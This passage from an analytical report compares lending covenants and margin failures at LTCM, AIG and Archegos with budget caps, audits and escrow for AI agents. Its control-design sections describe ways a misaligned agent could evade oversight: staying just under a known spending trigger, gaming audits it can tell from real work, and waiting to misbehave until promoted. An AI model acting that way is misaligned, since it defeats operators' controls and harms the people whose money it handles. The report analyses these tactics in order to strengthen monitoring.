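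Their data end in 2019, and lending standards may have slipped since. Bloomberg Law's *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans’ Last Line of Defense* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than a hundred loans made to heavily indebted companies in 2024 and 2025. The rating agency Moody's, which did the analysis, found that some of the maintenance covenants still in use were becoming more permissive as lenders competed for deals. Operators competing on their agents' speed may loosen controls for the same reason, but no study has tested this.

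### How audits set an agent's budget

A lender that has promised credit usually can't withdraw it until the borrower breaches a covenant, whereas most operators can revoke an agent's permissions whenever they like. Because these operators already have the right to cut permissions, the purpose of a trigger is to make the cut happen on time, even if nobody is watching or the agent is earning so much that nobody wants to interrupt it. This comparison is an inference from the loan studies.

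Baxi's Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy ties an agent's permissions to three audits. The first shortens the agent's instructions by different amounts and measures how well the agent still obeys them, counting only the worst result. The second questions the agent over five turns and includes a false claim to see whether the agent accepts it. The third puts the agent under pressure in an ethical dilemma and gives no credit unless the agent changes its position or becomes clearly less confident.

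Each score corresponds to a tier, and the lowest of the three sets the agent's permissions, so a strong result on one audit can't make up for a weak one on another. Baxi justifies this rule with earlier tests in which the scores were almost unrelated. But those tests covered only seven to nine models, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

At the lowest working tier, the agent carries out small, pre-approved tasks. Higher tiers let it accept contracts with checkable goals, find its own customers, hire other agents and finally modify itself. Each tier has a budget ceiling. An agent may pass a task only to another agent with a high enough tier, and the agent that delegates the task remains liable for the result. The rule matters because cutting an agent's authority works only if the agent can't get the same access elsewhere, as with borrowers who can't easily find another lender.

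Certified scores shrink over time by the factor e^(−λt), where t is the time since the audit and λ sets the speed. Suppose an agent's scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.84, every audit requires 0.80 for a $50,000 ceiling and 0.60 for a $10,000 ceiling, and λ is 1% a week. The lowest score falls below 0.80 after about five weeks, and below 0.60 after about 34 weeks. (Baxi describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, but this formula does the opposite.)

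The agent also faces random audits, and the daily chance of an audit rises with the time since the last one. If the rate is 1% per day, the chance is 1% on the first day after an audit and 9.5% on the tenth. This rule catches gradual decline, but an agent that has just passed an audit has a 94% chance of avoiding another for three days and could use that time to misbehave. A constant daily chance would remove the advantage of misbehaving right after an audit.

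Baxi proves three theorems about the scheme. The first is that an agent's exposure can't exceed the ceiling for its tier, which follows directly from the assumption that the system enforces the ceiling. Baxi defines exposure as the total of the penalties in the agent's contracts, which may be far less than the damage. If a contract carries a $1,000 penalty but gives the agent access to a database worth $1 million, only the $1,000 counts toward exposure. If an agent can modify itself, a budget ceiling is an even weaker guide to the harm it could do.

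The second theorem states that agents earn more by becoming more robust than by becoming more capable. It holds because income in the model depends only on an agent's tier, so greater skill never brings an agent more work. Baxi notes that the incentive to become more robust weakens if most jobs require only the lowest tier, or if too many agents qualify for higher tiers.

The third theorem, that average safety never falls as the economy grows, is false as stated. The measure averages each agent's lowest score, weighted by exposure. If existing agents have an exposure of $1 million and a score of 0.90, a newcomer with $200,000 and a score of 0.60 reduces the average to 0.85. The average can also fall as certificates age, because an agent whose score drops from 0.84 to 0.81 keeps the same ceiling.

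Baxi did not simulate the scheme and lists a simulation as future work. Baxi suggests enforcing the ceilings through deposits of computing power, public audit records and escrowed payments, but doesn't work out any of these methods. The scheme covers only tasks whose results a machine can verify, which excludes much of the work that companies might want to delegate.

To make the audits harder to game, Baxi would change the questions regularly and have at least three different models score the answers. That should stop an agent from memorising the test. But an agent that can tell an audit from real work could still game the audit without knowing the questions or the date in advance.

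Other schemes tie authority to different evidence. Chandra and colleagues, for example, use public support. Baxi rejects ratings based on past work because an agent that does well on easy tasks may fail on hard ones.

### A trigger set well below the cap

A covenant-style trigger could monitor daily how an agent uses its authority, whereas audits are occasional. The following design is inferred from lending practice, and its numbers are illustrative.

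Suppose an agent can spend up to $50,000 in any 24 hours. A payment counts as unexplained if it doesn't match an order or invoice that someone other than the agent created. If a payment would take the day's unexplained total above $5,000, a tenth of the cap, the system holds it, halves all the agent's limits and calls a reviewer. The agent can then spend at most $25,000 in total until the review is complete.

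The check has to come before the payment, because otherwise the agent could spend the whole $50,000 in one transaction before setting off the trigger. Halving the limits, instead of only blocking the payment, allows for the chance that some of the apparently explained payments rest on forged invoices. Stopping the agent would be safer, but expensive if false alarms are as common as they are in lending. If the agent could do irreparable damage with half its permissions, the operator should suspend it anyway.

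Griffin and colleagues' approach shows how to choose the threshold. Suppose an agent misuses its authority on one day in 1,000 and each false alarm costs $200.

| | Trigger at $2,000 | Trigger at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest days with a false alarm | 10% | 1% |
| Misuse caught | 90% | 70% |
| Cost over 1,000 days if missed misuse costs $20,000 | About $22,000 | About $8,000 |
| Cost over 1,000 days if missed misuse costs $200,000 | About $40,000 | About $62,000 |

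The looser trigger is cheaper if a missed case costs $20,000, but the tighter one is cheaper at $200,000. Missing a strategically timed failure costs more than missing an accident, so an operator who sets the trigger using past accidents will probably make it too loose for strategically timed failures.

A limit that is checked often needs a wider margin. In Chava and Roberts's data, the typical borrower started about one standard deviation from its threshold, and roughly a third of firms eventually breached. If an agent's daily figures followed a bell curve, a trigger one standard deviation above the average would go off on 16% of days, or about once a week. Reviewers who get a false alarm every week may soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

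### An agent that knows the trigger

Borrowers know their covenant thresholds because they are written in the contract. Covenants still work because a manager can't fully control sales, costs or customers, and can disguise bad results only for so long. But an agent directly controls its own spending. If it knows that the trigger is $5,000, it can take $4,900 every day, or $147,000 in 30 days, without setting it off.

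The operator could keep the threshold secret and change it at random. If it were equally likely to be anywhere between $1,000 and $5,000, an agent that took $3,000 would trigger an alarm half the time. But the agent might read the configuration file or work out the range from earlier alarms. The operator could also review a random 5% of days in full. An agent taking $4,900 a day would then go 20 days on average before a review and collect $98,000 in that time.

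A cap on total unexplained payments that resets only after a review works better. Suppose the system freezes the agent's spending before these payments exceed $20,000. The agent can then take $4,900 on only four days, even if it knows both thresholds. An honest agent that makes $500 of unexplained payments a day would need a review every 40 days.

This still depends on correctly identifying unexplained payments. If the agent can create invoices or persuade a colleague to approve them, it can make theft look like normal business. As with a firm that adjusts its accounts, someone independent has to compare the records with what the company actually received.

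An agent that behaves well until its operator promotes it is harder to catch than a firm that adjusts its ratios. The firm's accounts contain a misstatement that an auditor may find, and profits the firm books early are missing from later quarters. The waiting agent's record is accurate because it has done nothing wrong so far. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, the agent controls the signal used to set its level of control.

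Suppose 10% of agents are careless and each has a 10% chance of setting off the trigger each week, while 1% are waiting for more authority and never set it off. The other 89% are reliable. The operator promotes every agent that goes 20 weeks without setting off the trigger, raising its limit from $10,000 to $50,000.

| | Share before the trial | Share of those promoted | Authority they hold, averaged over all agents: before | After promotion |
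|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless agents | 10% | 1.3% | $1,000 | About $670 |
| Waiting agents | 1% | 1.1% | $100 | About $550 |

The trial removes most of the careless agents, so the average authority held by careless agents falls by a third, even though each promoted agent can spend five times as much. But it removes none of the waiting agents, whose average authority rises more than fivefold. The operator would see fewer accidents and might conclude that promotion had made the whole system safer.

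Promoting agents in smaller steps doesn't solve this, because an agent waiting for a $50,000 limit before it misbehaves can behave just as well at $20,000 and $35,000. The operator could instead raise the limit only for tasks that need it and lower it afterwards, which leaves fewer days on which the agent can do $50,000 worth of damage. The agent could still misbehave on one of those days, so the highest limit has to be an amount the operator can afford to lose.

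## Financial collapses in which exposure and default rose together

The covenant studies average over thousands of borrowers, few of which could have ruined their lenders. Official inquiries into large collapses cover far fewer cases, but they record what lenders knew and did day by day as a client's debts and risk of default grew together.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. It borrowed heavily to invest, and its bets included that the prices of similar assets would move closer together. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund had over $125 billion in assets at the end of August 1998 but only $2.3 billion of its own capital. A net loss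 of less than 2% of its assets would have wiped out that capital.

The working group, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, found that lenders had competed for hedge funds' business by loosening their terms. They generally collected variation margin, which covers current exposure, but in many cases they did not ask for initial margin, which covers its future growth. Each lender could also see only its own trades with a fund, which told it little about the fund's total risk.

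At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions, which made it more fragile. In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest assets, so the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow became wider. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, or 44% of its remaining capital.

In September LTCM's lenders began to value its positions at the lower prices they would fetch in a forced sale, and demanded more collateral. LTCM couldn't sell quickly because its positions were too large for the market. By 21 September it was two days from a possible default. The working group concluded that collateral had given the lenders a false sense of security, because a fund's ability to post more can disappear just when its lenders need it.

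After talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen firms put $3.6 billion into LTCM in return for 90% of the fund. They were mostly protecting themselves, since they expected a default to cost them more. Because LTCM didn't default, nobody knows how large those losses would have been.

The Basel Committee responded in January 1999 with *Sound practices for banks' interactions with highly leveraged institutions*, which set out how banks should assess such clients and limit their exposure to them. The US General Accounting Office, in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), blamed weak credit controls at banks and securities firms for letting the fund grow so large. Lenders had tightened their terms by then, but the President's working group warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time".

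### AIG, 2008

A unit of AIG, a large American insurer, sold credit default swaps on more than $500 billion of assets, including $78 billion of securities built largely from mortgages. AIG would have to pay if the assets defaulted, but it also had to post collateral much earlier, when their market value fell.

The first large collateral call came in July 2007, when the investment bank Goldman Sachs asked AIG for almost $2 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). The two companies then argued for more than a year over what the securities were worth, as the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs execs defend pursuit of payments from AIG* (2010) reports. Meanwhile, calls from AIG's counterparties kept growing.

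AIG's credit rating made the problem worse. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, two rating agencies warned in September 2008 that they might downgrade AIG. A downgrade would have led to billions of dollars in new collateral calls and let investors force AIG to buy securities from them for cash.

To see why such a trigger is dangerous, suppose a company has contracts with ten banks, each requiring an extra $1 billion in collateral if the company's rating falls below a certain grade. Each bank might reasonably think the company could find $1 billion. But all ten claims fall due on the day of the downgrade, so the company needs $10 billion when other lenders are least willing to help. The fear that it can't pay may be enough to cause the downgrade.

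The Federal Reserve rescued AIG that month in return for a stake of about 80%, and the bailout eventually reached $182 billion. Besides selling the swaps, AIG had lent out securities owned by its insurance companies and used the cash to buy mortgage-related assets. By the time of the rescue, it had lost around $50 billion on the swaps and the securities lending together.

The collateral protected the banks that collected it. Goldman Sachs says it had received $8.4 billion from AIG on one group of swaps covering about $13.9 billion, and that it also spent more than $100 million on insurance against AIG's default. Critics at the commission's hearing argued that Goldman's pursuit of payment eventually cost taxpayers billions. Both accounts can be true, because the payments that protected Goldman also drained cash from AIG.

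After the crisis, governments agreed to move standard derivatives into clearing houses, and the Basel Committee and IOSCO wrote the margin rules for the rest. Under those rules, a large financial firm must post initial margin from the start, so it has less collateral to raise suddenly when its condition worsens.

### Archegos, 2021

Archegos, which managed the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021 and cost the Swiss bank Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) is unusually detailed because the directors who commissioned it gave a law firm access to more than 10 million documents and over 80 interviews.

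Archegos mainly used total return swaps. In such a swap, the client pays the bank interest plus any loss on a share, and the bank pays the client any gain. The bank buys the share to cover itself. If the client can't pay after a fall, the bank is left with a share worth less than it cost.

Suppose a client posts $5,000 as initial margin for a swap on $25,000 of shares, a margin of 20%. If the shares rise to $30,000, the bank owes the client $5,000 in variation margin. If the initial margin is dynamic, the bank recalculates it as the position changes and keeps $1,000 of that payment to restore the 20%. If it is static, it stays at the original dollar amount and the bank pays out the full $5,000. The initial margin then covers only 16.7% of the position, and the client can use the cash to buy more shares elsewhere.

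Archegos had static margin at Credit Suisse, usually on swaps that ran for two years without resetting. When the underlying shares rose, the margin covered a smaller fraction of what the bank could lose.

The margin was also low to begin with. Until 2019 Archegos had posted 20% on average, and its swaps had never breached Credit Suisse's exposure limit. Archegos then asked for a lower margin, saying that a competitor required less. The bank cut the standard rate to 7.5%, reasoning that the swaps were mostly bets on falling prices and offset shares that Archegos held in another part of the bank. That reasoning no longer applied by September 2020, when Archegos had $9.5 billion of positions at the bank, more than three-quarters of them bets on rising prices. The average margin on its swaps was then 5.9%.

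The bank had kept two rights that could have corrected this. It could charge more when a position grew large relative to the share's daily trading, and it could demand extra margin at three days' notice. Staff cited these rights as a reason not to worry but never used either, for fear of losing the client.

Credit Suisse also had two limits on Archegos. One capped potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose in a default, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The other capped the estimated loss in a stress scenario, such as a market crash.

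| Date | Measure | Archegos | Limit | The bank's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | Over $200 million | $20 million | Accepted the business side's assurance that margins were adequate |
| July 2020 | Stress test | $828 million | $250 million | Discussed new margin rules but never introduced them |
| September 2020 | Milder stress test | Nearly $500 million | $250 million | Discussed the breach in committee but set no deadline |
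| February 2021 | Both | Above both limits | Raised to $50 million and $500 million | Approved the higher limits weeks after downgrading Archegos's credit rating |

The bank adopted the milder test in response to the breach. Staff on the business side argued that a "Bad Week" was a fairer test for Archegos than a "Severe Equity Crash", and the risk department agreed. In December the bank moved Archegos's swaps to a subsidiary with a higher limit, which Archegos breached immediately. The bank also let Archegos offset its positions with bets against whole market indices. These reduced the loss in a test where all shares fell together, but gave little protection if the few companies Archegos had backed fell on their own.

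The delay had some technical causes. The bank had changed its model of potential exposure in January 2020, and staff distrusted the new figures. The risk committees received data that were four to six weeks old. But Credit Suisse's special committee concluded that the bank's systems had identified the danger clearly enough and that people had failed to act.

No one at Credit Suisse was clearly responsible for acting. Each of the division's two heads believed that the American swaps business was the other's responsibility or outside his own. A former salesman who had looked after Archegos for years ran the unit that set its margins. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article from Risk.net, reports that British regulators reached a similar finding about London, where executives had handed their responsibilities to American colleagues through a service agreement.

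The bank earned $16 million in revenue from Archegos in 2020 and expected $40 million in 2021. At the 2020 rate, earning back the loss would have taken more than 340 years.

### The last six weeks

In February 2021, the credit risk team wanted Archegos to post another $1 billion. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million instead and got $500 million, most of which was surplus collateral the bank already held.

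Staff also calculated that dynamic margin, under the rules that already applied to Archegos's ordinary share purchases, would have required it to post about $3 billion more. The head of the margin unit asked for a less strict version, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal. On 8 March a senior committee heard that Archegos had $20 billion of positions in the swaps business, four times as much as the next largest client. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks failed, but the bank never collected it, and nobody at the meeting could later remember where the figure came from.

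| Extra margin considered | Amount | Share of the $5.5 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules for share purchases | $3 billion | 55% |
| Proposal sent to Archegos | $1.3 billion | 24% |
| Fallback chosen on 8 March | $250 million | 5% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes Archegos would have paid and the loss would otherwise have been the same. Credit Suisse's special committee declined to estimate how much the bank would have saved by acting differently. A demand for $3 billion might have made Archegos default earlier, although probably with smaller positions.

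Between 11 and 19 March, while Archegos was supposedly considering the proposal, it withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains from Credit Suisse. The bank owed Archegos the money but could have responded by demanding initial margin. The bank also extended $13 billion of swaps for two years at the old rates, apparently by mistake.

Shares in the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, began to fall on 22 March. The next day Archegos still had more than $600 million of surplus collateral at Credit Suisse. By 24 March the surplus was gone, and Archegos paid a further margin call of more than $175 million. That evening the bank told Archegos to expect a call of about $2.7 billion in the morning, and Archegos said it had no cash left. The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank could not recall hearing of Archegos before that night.

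On 25 March Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and at most $10 billion of equity. It asked them not to declare a default while it sold the positions slowly. They refused, and Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning.

Falling share prices linked Archegos's exposure to its default in three ways. They increased what Archegos owed, used up the money it needed to pay, and reduced what its banks could get for the shares they held as hedges. All the banks also had to sell similar shares at the same time. A junior analyst had warned of this in February, and also that simultaneous margin increases could force Archegos to sell. Archegos probably misled the bank about its total positions, but it had said that its holdings elsewhere were similar.

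Archegos had also never missed a margin call, even in the turmoil of March 2020, and this reassured Credit Suisse staff. But that record showed only that Archegos could pay calls of the size it had already received, not that it could pay $2.7 billion after other banks had taken the cash.

Several banks had Archegos as a client in the same week, which allows a comparison that a report on one collapse usually lacks. Credit Suisse was the only one using static margin, and it charged less margin than the others. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* notes that it also lost far more than its Wall Street competitors. This is some evidence that dynamic margin works. However, the banks also differed in how much they had financed and how quickly they sold, so the whole difference can't be attributed to margin. The comparison also doesn't show how often dynamic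 margin prevents a failure among ordinary clients.

Afterwards, Credit Suisse capped clients' gross positions, set minimum margins and imposed strict deadlines for fixing breaches. It removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay.

### Margin calls that forced more margin calls

At Archegos, the margin calls followed a fall in a few shares. In the UK in 2022, margin calls pushed down the price of government bonds, known as gilts. Pension schemes had invested in funds that borrowed to buy long-term gilts, because their value moves with the cost of future pensions. The lenders held gilts as collateral and could demand more when prices fell.

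On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Gilt prices fell sharply, and funds that had borrowed to buy gilts had to find collateral within days. Suppose a fund owns £300 million of gilts, bought with £200 million of borrowed money and £100 million of its own. If gilts fall by 20%, its holding is worth £240 million, and only £40 million of that is left after subtracting the debt. To return to its original ratio of borrowing, the fund has to sell £120 million of gilts, half its remaining holding. When many funds do this at once, prices fall again and lenders demand more collateral.

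The Bank of England broke the cycle on 28 September by promising to buy long-term gilts, and bought about £19 billion by mid-October. Many of the pension schemes behind the funds were not becoming insolvent. Higher interest rates also reduced the present value of the pensions they owed, so some were in better financial health than before. But the schemes couldn't move cash into the funds fast enough. Exposure and the risk of default can therefore rise together because a sound counterparty lacks cash. The Bank later recommended that the funds hold enough spare collateral to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

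The trade publication Energy Risk reported a more recent energy-market case in *Asian banks close out energy clients as Iran war bites*. Initial margin had risen by 566%, so a company that had posted $1 million would have needed about $6.7 million. Banks closed out some clients, and companies with short positions in jet fuel, which lose money when its price rises, faced losses of up to $100 million.

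A second Energy Risk article, *In Iran war, VAR models ease cliff effect on Ice and CME margins*, compared margins at three exchange groups. Margins at the European energy exchange EEX jumped by up to 105% in one day. They rose less at ICE and CME, which use value-at-risk models. These figures show how quickly a margin requirement can grow, but they don't establish that the forced closures drove prices up further, the way forced sales of gilts drove gilt prices down.

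Lenders can reduce such jumps by asking for more margin in calm periods. If the company in the example had already posted $3 million, its requirement would have risen by a factor of 2.2 instead of 6.7. But it would have had to lock up an extra $2 million in every year without a crisis, and a competing bank might have offered to accept less margin.

### What the Basel Committee asked for in 2024

In December 2024 the Basel Committee replaced its 1999 practices with new guidelines on counterparty credit risk. Like all the Committee's decisions, the guidelines have no legal force unless national authorities adopt them. They cover many of the problems the 1999 practices were written to solve.

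The Basel Committee says banks should see more of a client's affairs as their exposure to that client grows. A client that won't share enough information should face tighter limits and higher margins, or lose its account. Banks should also check what clients tell them, look into past sanctions, and avoid relying too much on a client's reputation or profitability. Credit Suisse did little of this with Archegos, which had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 under its earlier name. The bank didn't review the relationship until 2015, and then accepted what Archegos said about its own compliance.

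The guidelines say that margin should preferably respond to changes in a client's strategy, concentration and borrowing. A bank that uses static margin should set it high enough to cover unexpected changes, or rely on other controls. The guidelines warn about thinly margined swaps that don't reset. They also warn that paying variation margin to a client can increase the client's borrowing, as the payments to Archegos may have done.

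People outside the business that profits from the client should set the limits, and exceptions should need approval from an independent risk department. A bank must treat a breach caused by a price move as seriously as one caused by a new trade. If the data look wrong, it should approve a temporary exception while it finds the fault, rather than dismiss the breach. Credit Suisse ignored its potential exposure figures for a year because staff distrusted the model, which this rule would not have allowed.

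Banks should have a procedure for both general and specific wrong-way risk. They should consider treating a client as a specific case if it depends heavily on the assets behind its trades, even if it has no legal connection to them. This would include a fund like Archegos, whose survival depended on a few stocks. Banks should also check whether their models would have produced realistic loss estimates for LTCM and Archegos.

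*Basel stops short on wrong-way risk*, another Risk.net article, reports that the guidelines were an improvement but that experts doubted they would prevent another Archegos. The main criticism concerned wrong-way risk. Better Markets calls for binding gross limits, citing the weaknesses that the guidelines describe.

The record at Credit Suisse supports the sceptics. The bank already had limits, stress tests, a risk department and a contractual right to more margin. Under the guidelines, it would have been expected to use them properly, but banks can still give a client special margin terms for competitive reasons if they have "appropriate governance" and supporting analysis, and Credit Suisse had committees and analysis too. However, a supervisor who follows the guidelines can now object to a long-running breach before it causes a loss. It is hard to judge whether supervisors will do so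 until another large client gets into trouble.

### Enforcing a limit on a profitable agent

An operator could repeat each of Credit Suisse's mistakes with an AI agent, though these parallels are inferences. The operator could raise a spending cap because the agent keeps hitting it, replace a risk score that keeps setting off alarms, or move the agent to an account with a higher cap. Like static margin, a fixed deposit also covers a smaller share of the agent's authority as that authority grows. A $10,000 deposit covers 20% when the agent controls $50,000, but only 5% when it controls $200,000.

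The temptation to let an agent run after it breaches a limit is strongest when the agent makes money. Suppose an agent that earns $2,000 a day has breached a limit. Suspending it for a three-day review would cost $6,000. Letting it run carries a 2% chance of losing $500,000, an expected loss of $10,000, so the operator should suspend it. But a manager who lets it run will look right 98 times out of 100, and may get a bonus for the extra revenue.

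At Credit Suisse, the trades continued unless someone stopped them. An operator can reverse this by having software block any action above an agent's limit, so that the limit stays in force if a manager does nothing. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the agent should decide whether to raise the limit, and shouldn't raise it while a breach is under review. An operator can usually change an agent's terms at will, but may hesitate if customers have come to depend on the agent's work.

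Software can't remove the human decision altogether, and a cap limits nothing if a person approves every request to raise it. The operator should therefore record who approved each increase and what loss they accepted, and give every exception an end date after which the old limit returns automatically.

### When withdrawing authority causes damage

LTCM, AIG and the gilt funds all suffered when their lenders suddenly tightened terms. Cutting off an agent can also do harm, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of fuel for its company and is about to sell a matching contract to protect against a fall in price. If the operator cancels the agent's credentials between the two trades, a 10% fall in the fuel price costs the company $100,000.

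A trigger shared by many companies could spread the damage. If hundreds of them suspended their purchasing agents on the same afternoon because of a warning about one model, suppliers might lose most of their orders at once. AIG's rating clauses similarly allowed many counterparties to make claims after the same downgrade. Companies could reduce the shock by keeping staff or simpler software ready to take over essential orders.

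Giving notice would reduce this damage, but giving it to a misaligned agent has the same drawback as a grace period on a margin call. Archegos took out $2.4 billion after Credit Suisse had proposed stricter terms. Alexander Sokol, the founder of a risk software company, argues in *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant* (2026) that banks should watch advanced AI models as closely as they watch rogue traders, because a model may hide its behaviour and disrupt attempts to police it.

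A bank that suspects a trader of fraud can lock the trader out and have a colleague close the positions. An operator can do the same with an agent by cancelling all its credentials at once and giving its unfinished work to a person or a separate system. In the fuel example, the replacement would need permission to sell one contract of a fixed size, but no access to the rest of the company's money. The operator would also need its own list of open commitments, taken from banks and suppliers, because the agent might have left some out of its records.

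## A simulation of escrow, collateral and underwriting for AI agents

Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin but relied on its staff to do so. Under the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, software holds the money and releases it only when the agreed conditions are met. The standard covers jobs that a customer gives to another company's AI agent, and it specifies when each side pays and who bears the loss if the job fails.

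In a fee-only job, such as writing a report, the customer risks only the fee. The customer puts it in escrow, and the provider receives it once someone has checked the work. In a fund-involving job, such as trading or changing currency, the agent needs the customer's own money before anyone can check the result. If the agent loses that money, withholding the fee does little to make up for it. For these jobs, Hua and colleagues add an underwriter, a firm that promises to repay certain losses in return for a premium and may require collateral from the provider.

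The analysis covers only money so that losses are easy to measure. But an agent that writes a report may need to read confidential files, so a job that involves no money beyond the fee can still put more than the fee at risk.

### A $10 currency exchange, step by step

In Hua and colleagues' example, Andy tells his AI assistant to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars by a deadline. The assistant offers a provider's agent a fee of $0.50, payable on success. The agent asks for $2, and both sides sign the same agreement. Every later step must refer to a digital fingerprint of that agreement, so neither side can quietly change the terms.

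The assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow. The provider's agent then asks the underwriter to cover the release of the $10. The underwriter approves, requiring a $0.20 premium and $1 in collateral. Andy pays the premium, the provider locks up the $1, and the settlement software releases the $10. The provider's agent makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.

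If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, Andy files a claim. The underwriter pays his loss up to the policy's limit, and the provider's collateral funds part of that payment. The limit in the table is $10.

| | The exchange succeeds | The agent loses the whole $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Pays $2.20 in fee and premium | Gets back the $10 and the fee, but not the $0.20 premium |
| Provider | Earns $2 and gets its $1 back | Loses its $1 and earns nothing |
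| Underwriter | Keeps $0.20 | Loses $8.80 |

The software tracks the job through a fixed series of states, each of which allows only a few actions. While the job is waiting for collateral, for example, the provider can post it or refuse, but nobody can release the $10. (The standard leaves proof of the customer's consent to other protocols, such as AP2 and Verifiable Intent, and the transfer itself to payment systems such as x402.)

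If a customer hires the agent directly, either the customer or the underwriter can approve the release of the money. If an assistant acts for the customer, the assistant must sign along with either the customer or the underwriter. So once Andy has paid the premium, his assistant and the underwriter can release the $10 without asking him again.

The underwriter may also reject the job, the customer may decline the premium, or the provider may refuse to post collateral. The job then ends unless the human customer signs an override and accepts the whole risk. An assistant can't sign the override. But a customer in a hurry may sign even though a better-informed party has refused to take on the risk.

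### How the underwriter sets the collateral and premium

Hua and colleagues leave pricing to each underwriter but propose simple rules for their simulation. If p is the true probability of failure, the underwriter's estimate is

p̂ = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

An underwriter that detects every failure but has a 10% false-alarm rate will estimate a 14.5% chance of failure for an agent whose true chance is 5%.

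The underwriter then asks for a share c of the customer's money M as collateral:

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p̂ − m))).

This is an S-shaped curve. At the midpoint m, the collateral is half of M, and the steepness s sets how sharply the demand rises around that point. The premium covers the part of the loss that the collateral doesn't:

premium = p̂ × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ).

The loading, λ, is a mark-up for costs, profit and reserves. At λ = 0 the premium equals the expected payout.

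The table applies these rules to a $1,000 job with a midpoint of 20%, a steepness of 10 and no loading. In the simulation, the chance that a provider posts the collateral falls linearly from 90% when the demand is negligible to 10% when it equals the whole sum. If the provider refuses, the customer goes ahead without cover half the time.

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium | Chance the provider posts collateral | Chance the job runs without cover |
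|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $41 | 75% | 12% |
| 15% | $378 | $93 | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | $500 | $100 | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | $731 | $81 | 32% | 34% |
| 40% | $881 | $48 | 20% | 40% |

The premium falls for the riskiest jobs because the provider's collateral would pay for most of the loss, but few providers accept those terms. At a 40% chance of failure, a job is twice as likely to run without cover as with it, so the override leaves customers unprotected on many of the riskiest jobs.

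### What 5,000 simulated jobs showed

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs involving customers' money. The typical job was for about $55, but a few large ones raised the average to about $112. The probability of failure varied between jobs and averaged 15%, and a failure always cost the customer the whole sum. Each customer estimated the risk from 100 of the provider's past jobs, with some error added, and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium.

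In the first test, the underwriter knew every job's true risk, and the loading rose from 0, where premiums equaled the expected payout, to 1, where they were twice as high. The share of jobs with cover fell from 44.6% to 12.6%. Compared with a market without underwriting, customers' losses were 61% lower at zero loading but only 24% lower at a loading of 1. At the higher price, a customer who estimates the risk accurately gains from cover only if the collateral exceeds half the sum at risk, so the remaining buyers were mostly customers whose jobs were risky.

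The 61% overstates what customers gained because the calculation leaves out premiums. A customer who paid $93 for cover and then had a failure counts as having lost nothing. At zero loading, customers' total premiums are expected to equal what the underwriter pays from its own funds, so their average gain comes from the providers' collateral and from jobs that never ran.

By Hua and colleagues' formula, the premium with zero loading (no mark-up) equals the expected payout on each job, so the underwriter should break even on average. In the simulation it finished $1,412 in debt, and they conclude that a fair premium can't cover the largest losses. But the debt is the result of chance in a single run. Without collateral, the total for about 2,230 covered jobs would have a standard deviation of around $3,700, and collateral would only partly reduce it. A mark-up is still necessary because an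 underwriter that only breaks even on average will sooner or later meet a run of losses it can't pay. With a 10% loading, the simulated underwriter finished with $3,419.

Hua and colleagues then kept the loading at zero and made the underwriter less accurate. As the miss rate rose from 0 to 100%, with no false alarms, the share of jobs with cover rose from 44.6% to 82.0%, and the underwriter's debt grew to $67,483. An underwriter that misses every risk sets p̂ at zero and gives cover away. Insuring 4,100 jobs for nothing at an average loss of $16.80 each would lose about $69,000, which is close to the simulated debt. Hua and colleagues rightly warn that wide adoption is not a sign of health. Customers' simulated losses fell by as much as 91% in the same part of the test, but a bankrupt underwriter wouldn't have paid those customers.

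When false alarms were frequent, by contrast, the underwriter demanded collateral close to the full value of each job, and the number of failures fell by 40% to 42%. Hua and colleagues describe such reductions as an improvement in the health of the whole market. However, at full collateral only 10% of providers post it and half of the remaining customers override the requirement, so the rules cancel 45% of jobs, good and bad alike. Cancelling the same share of jobs at random would reduce failures by about as much.

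The simulated providers also behave no better when they have collateral at stake. The simulation therefore can't show whether a deposit deters misconduct.

### If larger jobs are more likely to fail

In the simulation, a job's size has no effect on its chance of failure, so the results contain no wrong-way risk. Hua and colleagues did not test the effect of wrong-way risk, and the figures below are this report's calculations from the published distributions.

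The expected loss on a job is the average of p × M:

average p × average M + correlation × standard deviation of p × standard deviation of M.

The average of p is 0.15 and its standard deviation is about 0.108. The average of M is about $112.20 and its standard deviation is about $201.30. If p and M are uncorrelated, the expected loss is $16.80. If their linear correlation is 0.5, the expected loss is $16.80 + 0.5 × 0.108 × $201.30, or about $27.70, 64% more.

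| Correlation between size and chance of failure | Expected loss per job | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.80 | None |
| 0.25 | $22.20 | 32% |
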